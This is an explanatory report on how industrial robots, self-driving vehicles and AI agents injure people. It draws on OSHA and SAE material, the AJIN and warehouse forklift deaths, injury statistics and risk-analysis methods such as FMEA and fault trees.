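# How Deployed Robots, Self-Driving Vehicles and AI Agents Harm Workers, Bystanders and Users

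## Harms, failures and the machines that cause them

Industrial robots, automated vehicles and AI agents all act on the world without a person carrying out each step. An industrial robot moves parts and tools through programmed motions, usually in a factory. An automated vehicle does some or all of its own driving. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to edit files or run commands, often without a person approving each step. Robots and automated vehicles are both called embodied AI, meaning software that senses its surroundings and controls a physical machine.

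Robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents act, so their failures can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm through a person who believes it. A robot arm can crush a hand, and an AI agent with the right password can erase records that a business and its customers depend on.

### The loop: sensing, deciding, acting, checking

Robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents all run the same sort of loop. The system takes in information, a program computes a command, some mechanism carries it out, and new information comes back about the result. "Deciding" here means only computing the next command.

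The parts of the loop are easy to identify in a robot arm. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes sensors that send signals to a computer, which sends commands back to the arm and to the tool at its tip. An arm that loads metal blanks into a press might rely on a conveyor sensor that signals when a blank arrives. The controller then calls up the stored motion for that event, and motors turn the joints. Other sensors measure how far the joints have moved, and the controller corrects any difference from the plan.

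A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, must also account for what other people on the road intend to do. Waymo, which runs a commercial fleet of them, says its software predicts the many paths that nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians might take, then sets the vehicle's own trajectory, speed, lane and steering. As the car moves, its sensors detect the changed scene and the process repeats. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind much of the vocabulary of automated driving, defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

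A coding agent's loop consists of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in OpenAI's Codex. The language model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. A surrounding program runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the user gets a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run of a rival product, in which an agent asked to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

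The last step in each of these loops is a check that covers only what somebody arranged to measure. Joint sensors confirm that the arm reached its position, but they don't show whether a hand was in the way. Similarly, a clean test run doesn't show what else the agent changed while getting the tests to pass.

### Workers, users and bystanders

Workers encounter the machine because their job puts them near it. Users choose the machine, or at least choose to ride in it or give it a task. Bystanders are people harmed by a system they neither operate nor use, such as a pedestrian at a crossing or a customer whose booking was in a database that someone else's agent could access.

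Workers consent to a robot's risks, but only in a limited way, because they take a job in which the employer picks the robot. In return, they should get more preparation than anyone else. OSHA advises that people who install, program, operate or repair robots receive safety training before they start and show that they can do the work safely. They should also have fences, stop devices and lockout/tagout, which means cutting a machine's power and locking it off before anyone works within its reach. They need these protections because some of them have to work where nobody else is allowed. For example, a programmer teaching an arm its motions may stand within its reach while the power is on, so OSHA's guidance limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second during teaching.

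Users consent more clearly but get less training. Drivers take no exam before switching on a car's steering assistance, for example. Users do often keep some control over the system. A driver can brake. Someone running Anthropic's coding agent can choose a mode in which it asks before every file edit and shell command, or one in which a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. The second mode is quicker, but it leaves the user out of most of the checking.

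Bystanders have not agreed to the risk, have had no training and usually have no stop button, so they have to rely on the machine's design, the conduct of the company running it and the law for protection. Harm to them is harder to excuse because a pedestrian can't reasonably be blamed for not reading the manual.

The categories of worker and bystander sometimes overlap. A cleaner who walks past a robot cell every night is an employee but understands the robot about as well as a passer-by would. OSHA's checklist includes awareness training for such people.

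### Hazards and four kinds of failure

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from failure modes. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as a powered arm with a person inside its reach. A failure mode is a way that a part, a person or a whole system fails to do what safety requires, such as a gate switch that sticks or a technician who skips the lockout. A hazard can exist even when every component works, and not every component failure puts someone in danger. Engineers trace the links between the two with formal methods such as FMEA, fault trees and STPA.

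The most familiar failure is a broken part, such as a gripper that drops its load or a camera that stops working. OSHA notes that robot programs do not account for the gradual wear of mechanical parts, so an old machine can move differently under the same instructions. Inspection and spare components take care of many of these problems.

The cause of harm is harder to see when a system works as designed but meets conditions it cannot handle. OSHA warns that a change in the process, or the breakdown of a conveyor or clamp nearby, can set off unexpected reactions in a robot "even if everything is working as designed and validated". SAE International makes a similar distinction in its definitions. A camera fault that stops a car's software from reliably finding the lane markings counts as a system failure, but a momentary lapse by a driver-assistance feature does not if it stems from the limits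 of the design. So a car can miss an obstacle that its designers never equipped it to recognise without having a system failure as the standard defines it. The distinction matters to an investigator, who could search the wreck for a defective component and find none.

A machine's design can also lead people to make mistakes. In an example from OSHA, a worker facing a robot presses the control for left, and the arm moves to the worker's right because it hangs from overhead and its left is not the worker's. The most common problem, according to OSHA, is over-familiarity, where people who know a machine well put themselves in a dangerous position while programming or fixing it. The equivalent in cars is overreliance, which means depending on automation so much that one stops checking it. Blaming the individual in such cases is often accurate, but it does little good if the next person at the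 same controls is likely to make the same mistake.

Harm can also come from the way work is organised around the machine. OSHA lists time pressure as a source of hazard, because when employers or workers want to restart production quickly, people skip shutdown steps and lose track of where their colleagues are standing. Staffing and targets can also cause harm. Even when a machine runs perfectly and nobody makes a mistake, it can set a pace that wears people out.

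Accidents seldom fit a single category. Suppose dust blocks a sensor, the line stops, a supervisor wants it running again, and a technician reaches in without locking off the power. An engineer could call that a sensor problem, a manager a rule violation, and a union understaffing. All of them might be right, and each explanation implies a different repair.

### Safe states and operating limits

A safe state is a condition of little danger that a system can enter after a fault. For a robot arm, that usually means stopped with the power off. Shutting an arm down still takes some care, because springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders go on storing energy after the power is cut, and an arm that loses hydraulic pressure can drop on whoever is below.

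The safe state of a vehicle is less obvious. SAE International calls it the minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle can reach it by pulling onto the shoulder or by stopping in its lane, which is dangerous on a fast road. Under the standard, the choice depends on the fault and the surroundings, so choosing safely requires the software to perceive the surroundings correctly.

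An AI agent is easy to stop, but stopping it does not undo what it has already done. One key press cancels whatever Anthropic's coding agent is running, and its file edits can be reversed because the program takes a snapshot of each file before changing it. It takes no such snapshot of databases and other remote systems, so a remote record that the agent deletes can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup. Useful protection therefore means limiting beforehand what the agent can access, a principle that security engineers call least privilege.

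Operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds or tasks for which a system was designed. They can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Narrow limits make automation much easier, which is why driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have existed for decades. Conditions can also move outside the limits during a trip, such as when rain starts or lane markings fade. The SAE standard describes a car that uses its map and other sensors to get through a short stretch of missing lane lines, but has to hand the driving back to the driver when it meets a longer one.

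A coding agent's closest equivalent to operating limits is the set of folders, commands and outside services it can use. These limits can have gaps. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox (a barrier restricting what a program can access) applies only to the product's own command tool. Tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where software could drive anywhere a typical human driver could. At Level 1, the software controls either steering or speed. At Level 3, it does all the driving but needs a person ready to take over on request. Most arguments about safety concern Levels 2 and 4.

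At Level 2, a form of driver assistance that SAE International calls "partial driving automation", the system steers and controls speed while the human driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. The software misses some objects and events, and the driver has to respond to these immediately, often without warning. The driver can switch the feature off at any moment. Someone who looks at a phone instead of the road is still the driver, because the standard assigns roles according to the system's design, not what people actually do. The standard defines the driver's duty but does not address whether people can keep it up for an hour on an empty motorway, though it mentions monitoring the user as a countermeasure to overreliance.

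SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 systems to detect and enforce their own operating limits, but it does not expect this of Level 2 systems. At Level 2, the driver judges when to switch the feature on.

A Level 4 automated driving system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human ready to take over. If a fault occurs, or the car is about to leave its limits, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. The person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. The system may delay a passenger's request to switch it off, because an abrupt handover could cause a crash. Such a delay would be unacceptable at Level 2.

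People elsewhere may still help a Level 4 car by giving it information or advice, which SAE International's standard calls remote assistance. In the standard's example, the car stops for an object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. The software does the driving throughout. If the worker steered or braked, that would be remote driving, which the standard treats as driving by a human.

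The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how safe the vehicle is. Each level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can offer several. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tells the public that even the highest automation available to consumers requires a driver's undivided attention. Most people therefore encounter Level 4 vehicles as paying passengers or pedestrians.

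### Choosing a protection

Safety professionals rank protections by how little they depend on people's behavior. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, puts removing the hazard first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as barriers, then work practices including training, and finally personal protective equipment. For a robot cell, the best fix might be to move a grease point outside the fence so that nobody needs to go in. A gate that stops the robot when it opens is the next best option. Warning lights and training rank lower because they work only when people notice the lights and remember the training. By the same logic, driving software that will not engage off the motorway protects better than a dashboard message asking drivers not to use it there.

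### Why the older robots matter

Many of the industrial robots in the accident record ran fixed programs with no machine learning, repeating motions that a person had stored in them, so calling them AI is a stretch. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, judged that most of the deaths in that period appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. By contrast, a single large neural network, trained as a whole, now controls Waymo's cars, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

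The old record is still relevant to robots with learned behaviour, because the injury is the same however the computer arrived at the command. Fixed programs can also surprise the person standing next to the robot, even though they are predictable in principle. OSHA notes that some movements in a complex program happen so rarely that workers do not expect them, and that one program can call up another with different speeds and positions. Being able to anticipate the motion protects workers, and learned behaviour is unlikely to make that easier.

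The safeguards for traditional robots carry over less well to newer machines. Layne concludes that the most effective ways to prevent accidents with traditional robots are to keep people out of the robot's enclosure and to shut off and lock out all power during non-routine work. Mobile robots and those built to work beside people often have no enclosure, and a public street cannot have one. Evidence of how often a neural network will mistake one object for another has to come from the newer systems, because most of the older factory machines did no object recognition.

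## Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

### A restart at AJIN USA

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped an assembly line at a factory in Cusseta, Alabama, owned by AJIN USA, which supplies car parts to Hyundai and Kia. Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, had worked there for about three months. She went into a robot cell, a gated enclosure of robots and other machinery, to help find the problem. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine. She died in hospital the next morning.

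The fullest account of her death is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*, a judge's ruling on AJIN's challenge to the citations it received. AJIN's written lockout procedure required workers entering a cell to switch the robots to manual mode, open a gate wired to shut the robots off, and hang their own locks on the gate so that nobody could close it behind them. Each person had to add a lock even if the gate already had one, but nobody hung a lock that day.

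Security camera footage shows that entering cells without locking the gate was ordinary. About 15 minutes before the accident, Elsea walked past a supervisor into one cell without locking the gate, and she entered another a few minutes later. Other workers, including a team leader, did the same. When a machine in a third cell failed, the assembly manager and another supervisor went in without locks, and Elsea followed. She was standing about half a metre from her supervisor when the arm hit her. She had been in the job for three months and could reasonably have concluded that this was normal practice.

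AJIN's managers had known about the problem for at least 20 months. In a later plea agreement, the company admitted that its general manager for human resources had warned other managers in October 2014 that employees were skipping lockout and that some managers condoned it. The factory's safety manager raised the problem again in November 2015 and in May 2016, six weeks before Elsea died.

OSHA had inspected the factory that March, and its inspector saw nobody break the lockout rules. But two operators testified that word of the visit had spread, and one recalled that "everyone scrambled to find their PPE" (personal protective equipment). An inspection that workers know about is weak evidence of what they do on an ordinary Saturday, and the security camera footage was much better evidence.

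OSHA proposed penalties of $2,515,737. The U.S. Department of Labor (2016) first counted 23 violations and said that OSHA had also cited two staffing agencies. The count later became 51, because each entry without a lock broke three parts of the lockout standard. AJIN wanted the judge to treat the entries as a single violation. The judge refused, reasoning that one worker's compliance would not ensure another's, and upheld separate penalties of $124,709 for most of them. The judge also threw out several citations for lack of proof and downgraded five others about welding machines from willful to serious, cutting the penalty for each of the five by 90%. AJIN ended up owing just over $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023).

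AJIN was also prosecuted, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to willfully violating a safety standard, which is only a misdemeanour even when a worker dies (Insurance Journal, 2020). The court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate.

On 17 September 2025, a robotic machine crushed a 45-year-old employee to death at a Palermo's Pizza factory in West Milwaukee, Wisconsin, according to FOX6 News' *Palermo's Pizza employee death investigation at West Milwaukee facility*. Police contacted OSHA, and the company told Wisconsin Public Radio that it was cooperating with investigators. Food Manufacturing's *Robotic Machine Crushes Worker at Pizza Factory* described the victim as a bakery manager who had also worked in sanitation. These reports don't establish what the machine was doing or whether anyone had locked it off. An unofficial copy of OSHA's enforcement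 data, *OSHA Violations in West Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, lists $52,960 in penalties from an inspection of Palermo Villa, Inc., but gives no date or list of violations, so the penalties may be unrelated to the death.

### The injury counts

US death records have no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government database of deaths at work, for terms such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". Layne then reviewed the matches by hand to confirm that a robot was involved, and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, an average of between one and two a year.

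Elsea's death was fairly typical. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83%), and the rest involved mobile robots, a group that includes driverless forklifts. In 32 cases (78%), the description mentioned the robot making contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records gave the task for 17 of them, and 12 of those were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

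Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and 16 of the 22 after. The danger may have shifted towards maintenance as fences improved. But the database allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so the later records may just be more detailed. The share of records that gave the type of robot also rose, from about half to nine in ten.

Non-fatal injuries are far more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In 52% of them, someone was caught or crushed, and another 36% were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often. Of the accidents, 46% happened during operation and 43% during maintenance. The difference from the US deaths is smaller than this split suggests, because the typical "operation" accidents did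 not happen during routine production. They included workers removing foreign objects without stopping the robot properly, and robots moving suddenly while someone dealt with an emergency.

Lee and colleagues classed unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents. They also examined three companies' risk assessments and found that none considered the operators' psychological or personal traits, an omission they want corrected. That seems sensible but limited, because the label "unsafe behaviour" would fit Elsea's last entry into the cell while leaving out two supervisors and 20 months of warnings.

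*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 77 robot accidents that caused severe injuries and that US employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, in which the most common injury was an amputated finger. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs and pelvises, often after someone stepped into the robot's path. The causes included guards that workers could easily bypass, lockout failures, and collision detection that could not pick out a single limb.

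### What the counts miss

None of these studies can give an injury rate, because nobody recorded exposure, the hours people spent within reach of a robot. This makes trends very hard to interpret. Layne's count stayed roughly level over 26 years while annual worldwide installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Robots may have become much safer, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots American factories were running, and an even worse measure of how often people went inside the fences. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but this means little unless we know how many robots Korean factories use.

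The studies can show how robots hurt workers, but not whether a factory with robots is safer than the same factory without them. Robots took over some jobs because those jobs injured people, and a list of robot injuries leaves out the injuries that robots prevented, such as hands crushed in a press.

The counts are also incomplete. Layne's search could miss deaths recorded only as entanglement in machinery. The severe-injury data depend on employers' reports and cover only hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes. They also leave out states that run their own safety programmes, including Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study. Strain injuries from the pace of work, a major issue in warehouses, hardly appear in any of these figures.

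The databases omit near misses. AJIN admitted that workers had entered cells without following lockout procedures five other times in the 15 minutes before the accident. If the robot had stayed still for another minute, no database would have recorded any of those entries or Elsea's.

### Why people go inside the fence

A robot cell protects people mainly by keeping them out, which works well until something inside needs manual work. At AJIN, welding wore down the robots' tips, which workers had to replace with a wrench. Welding dust also stuck to the sensors that detected parts, so workers had to go in, take out the part and wipe the sensor by hand. Both jobs were routine, and the full lockout could take longer than wiping the sensor.

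People skip disconnecting the power because they are under pressure to restart the line and because the robot is not moving. But a robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one with no power. If it is waiting only for a signal from a sensor, clearing that sensor can supply the signal and start the next movement. The worker who fixes the fault may therefore set the arm moving, with no warning and no one at the controls.

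Some faults are also hard to diagnose when a machine is switched off. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA report on a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor in 2018 and asked the operator to restart the robots to check the repair. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble, stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle, and died when its arm came down. Lockout alone could not have protected the worker, because the test required the robots to move. It would have been safer for the worker to watch from outside the robots' area, or for the robots to move slowly while the worker held a stop control.

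The layout of a robot cell can reduce workers' need to enter it. At AJIN, workers could reach some sensors from the front by leaning through a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts them. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear could not be reached from the front and had no light curtain. Moving the sensor, or adding a device to blow the dust off it, would have removed the need to go in.

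### Interlocks and lockout

An interlock is a switch on a gate that stops the machine when the gate opens. It detects only the gate's position, so the machine can run with a worker still inside if the gate closes again or someone restores the circuit from a control panel. Light curtains can have the same weakness, because a person who has walked all the way through the beams no longer interrupts them.

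Workers have been killed and injured inside robot enclosures despite safeguards meant to stop the robot when someone enters. *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a December 2024 case in which an 18-year-old entered an enclosure to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended, but a co-worker who did not know that anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the interlocked door from the inside. The arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines.

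People can also get in without opening the gate. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment* describes a 2020 death involving a machine that stacks goods on pallets. It was not a robot arm, but the same could happen at a robot's safety gate. A dairy worker trying to clear a jam or adjust a part slipped through a gap between the frame and the safety gate. Because the gate stayed closed, the interlock did not trip, and a moving panel trapped and killed the worker.

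Lockout protects workers whom the person at the control panel cannot see. Each worker puts a personal lock on the power switch and keeps the only key, so pressing reset does nothing until the last person has come out and removed the last lock. AJIN's procedure similarly used locks to hold the gate open, so the interlock could not reconnect the robots while anyone was inside.

A proper lockout also has to release any stored energy, and workers should test it by trying to start the machine before they rely on it. These steps take time, and people have to follow them every time. Lockouts and interlocks therefore work best together. If a worker forgets the lock, the interlock still offers protection. The lock is needed because a colleague who thinks the cell is empty might otherwise start the machine.

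### Sharing space with a moving robot

Fences make little sense where a person and a robot work on the same part. One alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be still before anyone can touch it. The required distance has to cover everything that moves while the robot is coming to a halt. In simplified form:

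S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + m

Here S is the minimum separation, v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed. The system takes time t_r to react and then t_s to stop the arm. The arm travels a distance b while braking, and m is a margin for sensing errors.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm moves 0.10 metres before the brakes act and, slowing evenly, another 0.15 metres before it stops. With a sensing margin of 0.20 metres, the total is:

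0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres

These numbers are only illustrative. The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. A sensor that takes an extra 0.1 seconds to respond adds 0.26 metres, because both the person and the robot keep moving during the delay. Halving the arm's speed, with equally strong brakes, reduces the distance to about 0.69 metres, so it helps to slow the robot in stages as somebody approaches.

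The calculation depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. Someone who runs or stumbles forward at 3 metres per second would need 1.65 metres. The sensors also have to detect the part of the body nearest the robot. If a system tracks a torso but misses an outstretched arm, there may be no margin left by the time it responds.

Power and force limiting, by contrast, allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. Sensors in the arm detect unexpected resistance, and the controller stops the motion. Speed limits also matter, because a heavy arm moving quickly can do damage in the first instant of a collision, before any sensor can respond. This is one reason the method suits small, light arms better than the big machines that weld car bodies.

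Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments in which the German Aerospace Center drove a lightweight robot arm, sometimes holding a screwdriver, knife or needle, into materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools cut and stabbed deep into the soft tissue. With force detection and automatic stopping, contact forces fell sharply and the researchers saw no injuries. They still concluded that such robots are safe only at limited speed and with tools that have no sharp edges. Sharp tools concentrate force on a small area, so 100 newtons on a one-square-millimetre point presses on the skin a hundred times harder than the same force spread over a square centimetre of padding.

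A robot with force limits can still be dangerous if the rest of its set-up is unsafe. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the robot had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. But it had a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect a person nearby, and the inadequate risk assessment had not allowed for a child moving unpredictably.

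### New rules for robots and machinery

The chess accident helps explain why ISO 10218:2025, the revised international safety standard for industrial robots, drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can now count as collaborative, and only after somebody has verified and validated it. Hamrikova and colleagues rightly welcome the change. A buyer who hears that a robot is collaborative may assume it is safe to stand next to, but no manufacturer can promise that without knowing what the robot will be holding.

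The new edition also incorporates the earlier technical specification on working alongside robots. It lists three ways for people and robots to share a space, which designers can combine: separation monitoring, force limiting, and hand guiding, where a person moves the arm directly. The 2011 edition had a fourth, a monitored stop, which the new edition classes as an ordinary safety function. A new annex describes how to check that protective measures work, including by inspection, practical tests and measurement. The standard still leaves the choice of risk-analysis method mostly to the designer. It was written around fixed arms and does not solve the problems raised by humanoid robots, which may fall over when the power goes off.

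The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is legally binding, whereas companies generally follow ISO standards by choice or because a contract or law refers to them. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). EU law treats a robot arm on its own as partly completed machinery, so much of the responsibility falls on the integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working cell.

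The regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, and requires manufacturers to protect control systems against tampering, including over a network. An independent body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, such as a learned system that decides whether a person is close enough for the robot to stop. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that change. Existing machines are exempt unless they are substantially modified, so a robot cell already in service can keep its old gate and hard-to-reach sensors.

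## A driverless forklift death examined by three methods

### The accident at the bottling plant

Driverless forklifts work in the same aisles as people, so a fence cannot protect them. On 9 December 2015, one killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in a water-bottling company's warehouse in Washington State, where he had worked for about a year. The state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme investigated his death. The programme studies deaths at work to prevent similar ones.

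The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the company's forklifts, which moved pallets of bottled water and navigated by lasers and reflectors. When a forklift's safety sensors detected something in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to trigger an emergency stop before removing it. The emergency stop kept the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. Without it, the forklift started again as soon as the obstacle was gone.

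Often the obstacle was only a strip of plastic wrapping that had torn off a pallet during loading and stuck to the forks. If the strip hung into the sensors' field, the forklift stopped. Employees said that these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms.

Nobody reported seeing the accident begin. An alarm went off, and shortly afterwards another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the coordinator slumped over a forklift. The forklift then began to move again. The colleague triggered the emergency stop and called for help, but the coordinator had severe chest and jaw injuries and died. Investigators believe he had bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove a strip of plastic without first triggering the emergency stop. He was probably outside the sensors' field. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and lowered the forks, crushing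 him against the wheel cover.

The forklift carried signs warning people not to stand under the forks. The slideshow version of *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* shows that the forklift also had an emergency-stop button and a rope pull on each side. State rules already required employers to keep people out from under the raised parts of such vehicles.

The investigators recommended that employers copy the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own written procedures, train workers in the specific hazards, and use refresher courses and spot checks to verify compliance. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, repeated this advice for a national audience. After the death, the company trained employees to trigger the emergency stop first and to cut strips away with a long-handled snipping tool.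 The tool is probably the better measure, because it keeps people out from under the forks even when they forget the emergency stop. None of the recommendations concerned the automatic restart.

FACE says its data are preliminary and its narrative is not a final ruling on the cause. The analyses below assume the sequence of events that the investigators considered likely. Their scores and probabilities are illustrative and do not come from the investigation.

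### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the components of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect on the whole system. The team then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, where 10 for detection means hardest to detect. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

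An FMEA of the forklift might include these rows, with illustrative scores:

| Part or step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor | Dirt blocks its view | Forklift hits a person in its path | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Pallet wrapping | Strip tears off and hangs from the forks | Forklift stops and pallets wait | 4 | 10 | 3 | 120 |
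| Emergency-stop button | Contact sticks | Forklift can restart after a worker presses the button | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Worker clearing a strip | Skips the emergency stop | Forklift restarts with a person under the forks | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |

The last row describes the accident, but a team that listed only the machine's parts would have missed it. According to the investigators, the sensor detected the plastic, the forklift stopped, the alarm sounded, and the forklift restarted when its path was clear, all as designed. A team that also listed the steps of the job could have found the problem if somebody knew how workers actually cleared the strips.

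The multiplication is harder to defend. The three scales are ordinal, so they only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not two and a half times worse, and any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. If the team had labelled its worst severity 20 instead of 10, the dirty sensor's score would have doubled to 200, while the torn wrapping's would have stayed at 120. The two would have swapped places in the queue without any new information about the forklift.

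PTCOG (2026), a particle-therapy group's risk report on quality checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges this problem in its own use of FMEA. It notes that statements like "twice the risk" have no formal validity on such scales, and that averaging different raters' scores is unjustified. It adds that a larger product does not reliably mean a higher risk, particularly when a failure is severe but rare. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, an earlier critique of the version that carmakers used, calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

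The detection score is also a problem because, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out, making a failure easier to detect can sharply cut the product of the scores without reducing the hazard. At the bottling plant, detection contributed to the accident, because the forklift detected the plastic, stopped, and sounded the alarm that brought a man to its forks.

Defenders of the risk priority number can reply that it was never meant to measure risk. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) treats it as a guide to where limited resources should go first, so that a team works on a problem scored 900 before one scored 30. That is reasonable for scores so far apart, but it helps much less with scores of 100 and 120, whose order can depend on how somebody labelled the scale. The car industry no longer multiplies the three ratings.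 According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, teams using the industry's current handbook look them up together in a table, so that low scores elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity.

FMEA also takes time that busy workplaces may not have. In a hospital trial reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others failed because participants had no time. Analysts using FMEA also consider one cause of an effect at a time, but the forklift death occurred only because several things happened together.

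### A fault tree, and a cause that breaks it

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident or other unwanted event at the top, lists below it what could cause it, and connects the causes to the event with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

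A simple tree for the forklift death looks like this:

```
Forklift crushes a worker who is clearing debris
└─ AND
   ├─ Worker clears the debris with the power on
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ never learned to use the emergency stop
   │     ├─ knows the rule but skips it
   │     └─ presses the button, but it fails
   ├─ Forklift restarts while the worker is within reach
   └─ Sensor misses the worker
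```

Suppose that workers at one site clear debris 50 times a year. For each removal, let the chances under the OR gate be 0.05, 0.14 and 0.01. No two of these can be true of the same removal, so they add up to 0.2. Let the chance of a restart while the worker is within reach be 0.01, and the chance that the sensor misses the worker be 0.1. If these are independent, the AND gate multiplies them:

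50 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 deaths a year

That is one death per century at one site, or about one a year across 100 similar sites. A single site would have about an 82% chance of going 20 years without a death, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety.

The tree can also be used to compare remedies. Training that halved the share of removals done with the power on would halve the deaths. A design change that cut unexpected restarts from 0.01 to 0.001 would reduce them by 90%.

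However, the calculation assumes that a restart and a missed worker are independent events. At the bottling plant they probably had the same cause. The sensors miss a worker who kneels under the forks to reach a strip, because he is outside their field. When he pulls the strip away, he clears the field, and the forklift restarts while he is still under the forks.

The correct rule for an AND gate is:

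P(restart and miss) = P(restart) × P(miss, given a restart)

Independence lets the analyst use 0.1 for the last term. Now suppose that every dangerous restart happens while the worker is kneeling in the blind spot. The last term becomes 1, and the result is:

50 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 deaths a year

The expected number of deaths is ten times higher, although none of the four original inputs has changed. Across all removals, the sensor could still miss the worker only one time in ten, but it would miss the worker on the occasions when a miss was fatal.

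*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a real example from aviation. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft's smoke-removal system needed power to open its valves, and the battery malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit supplying that power.

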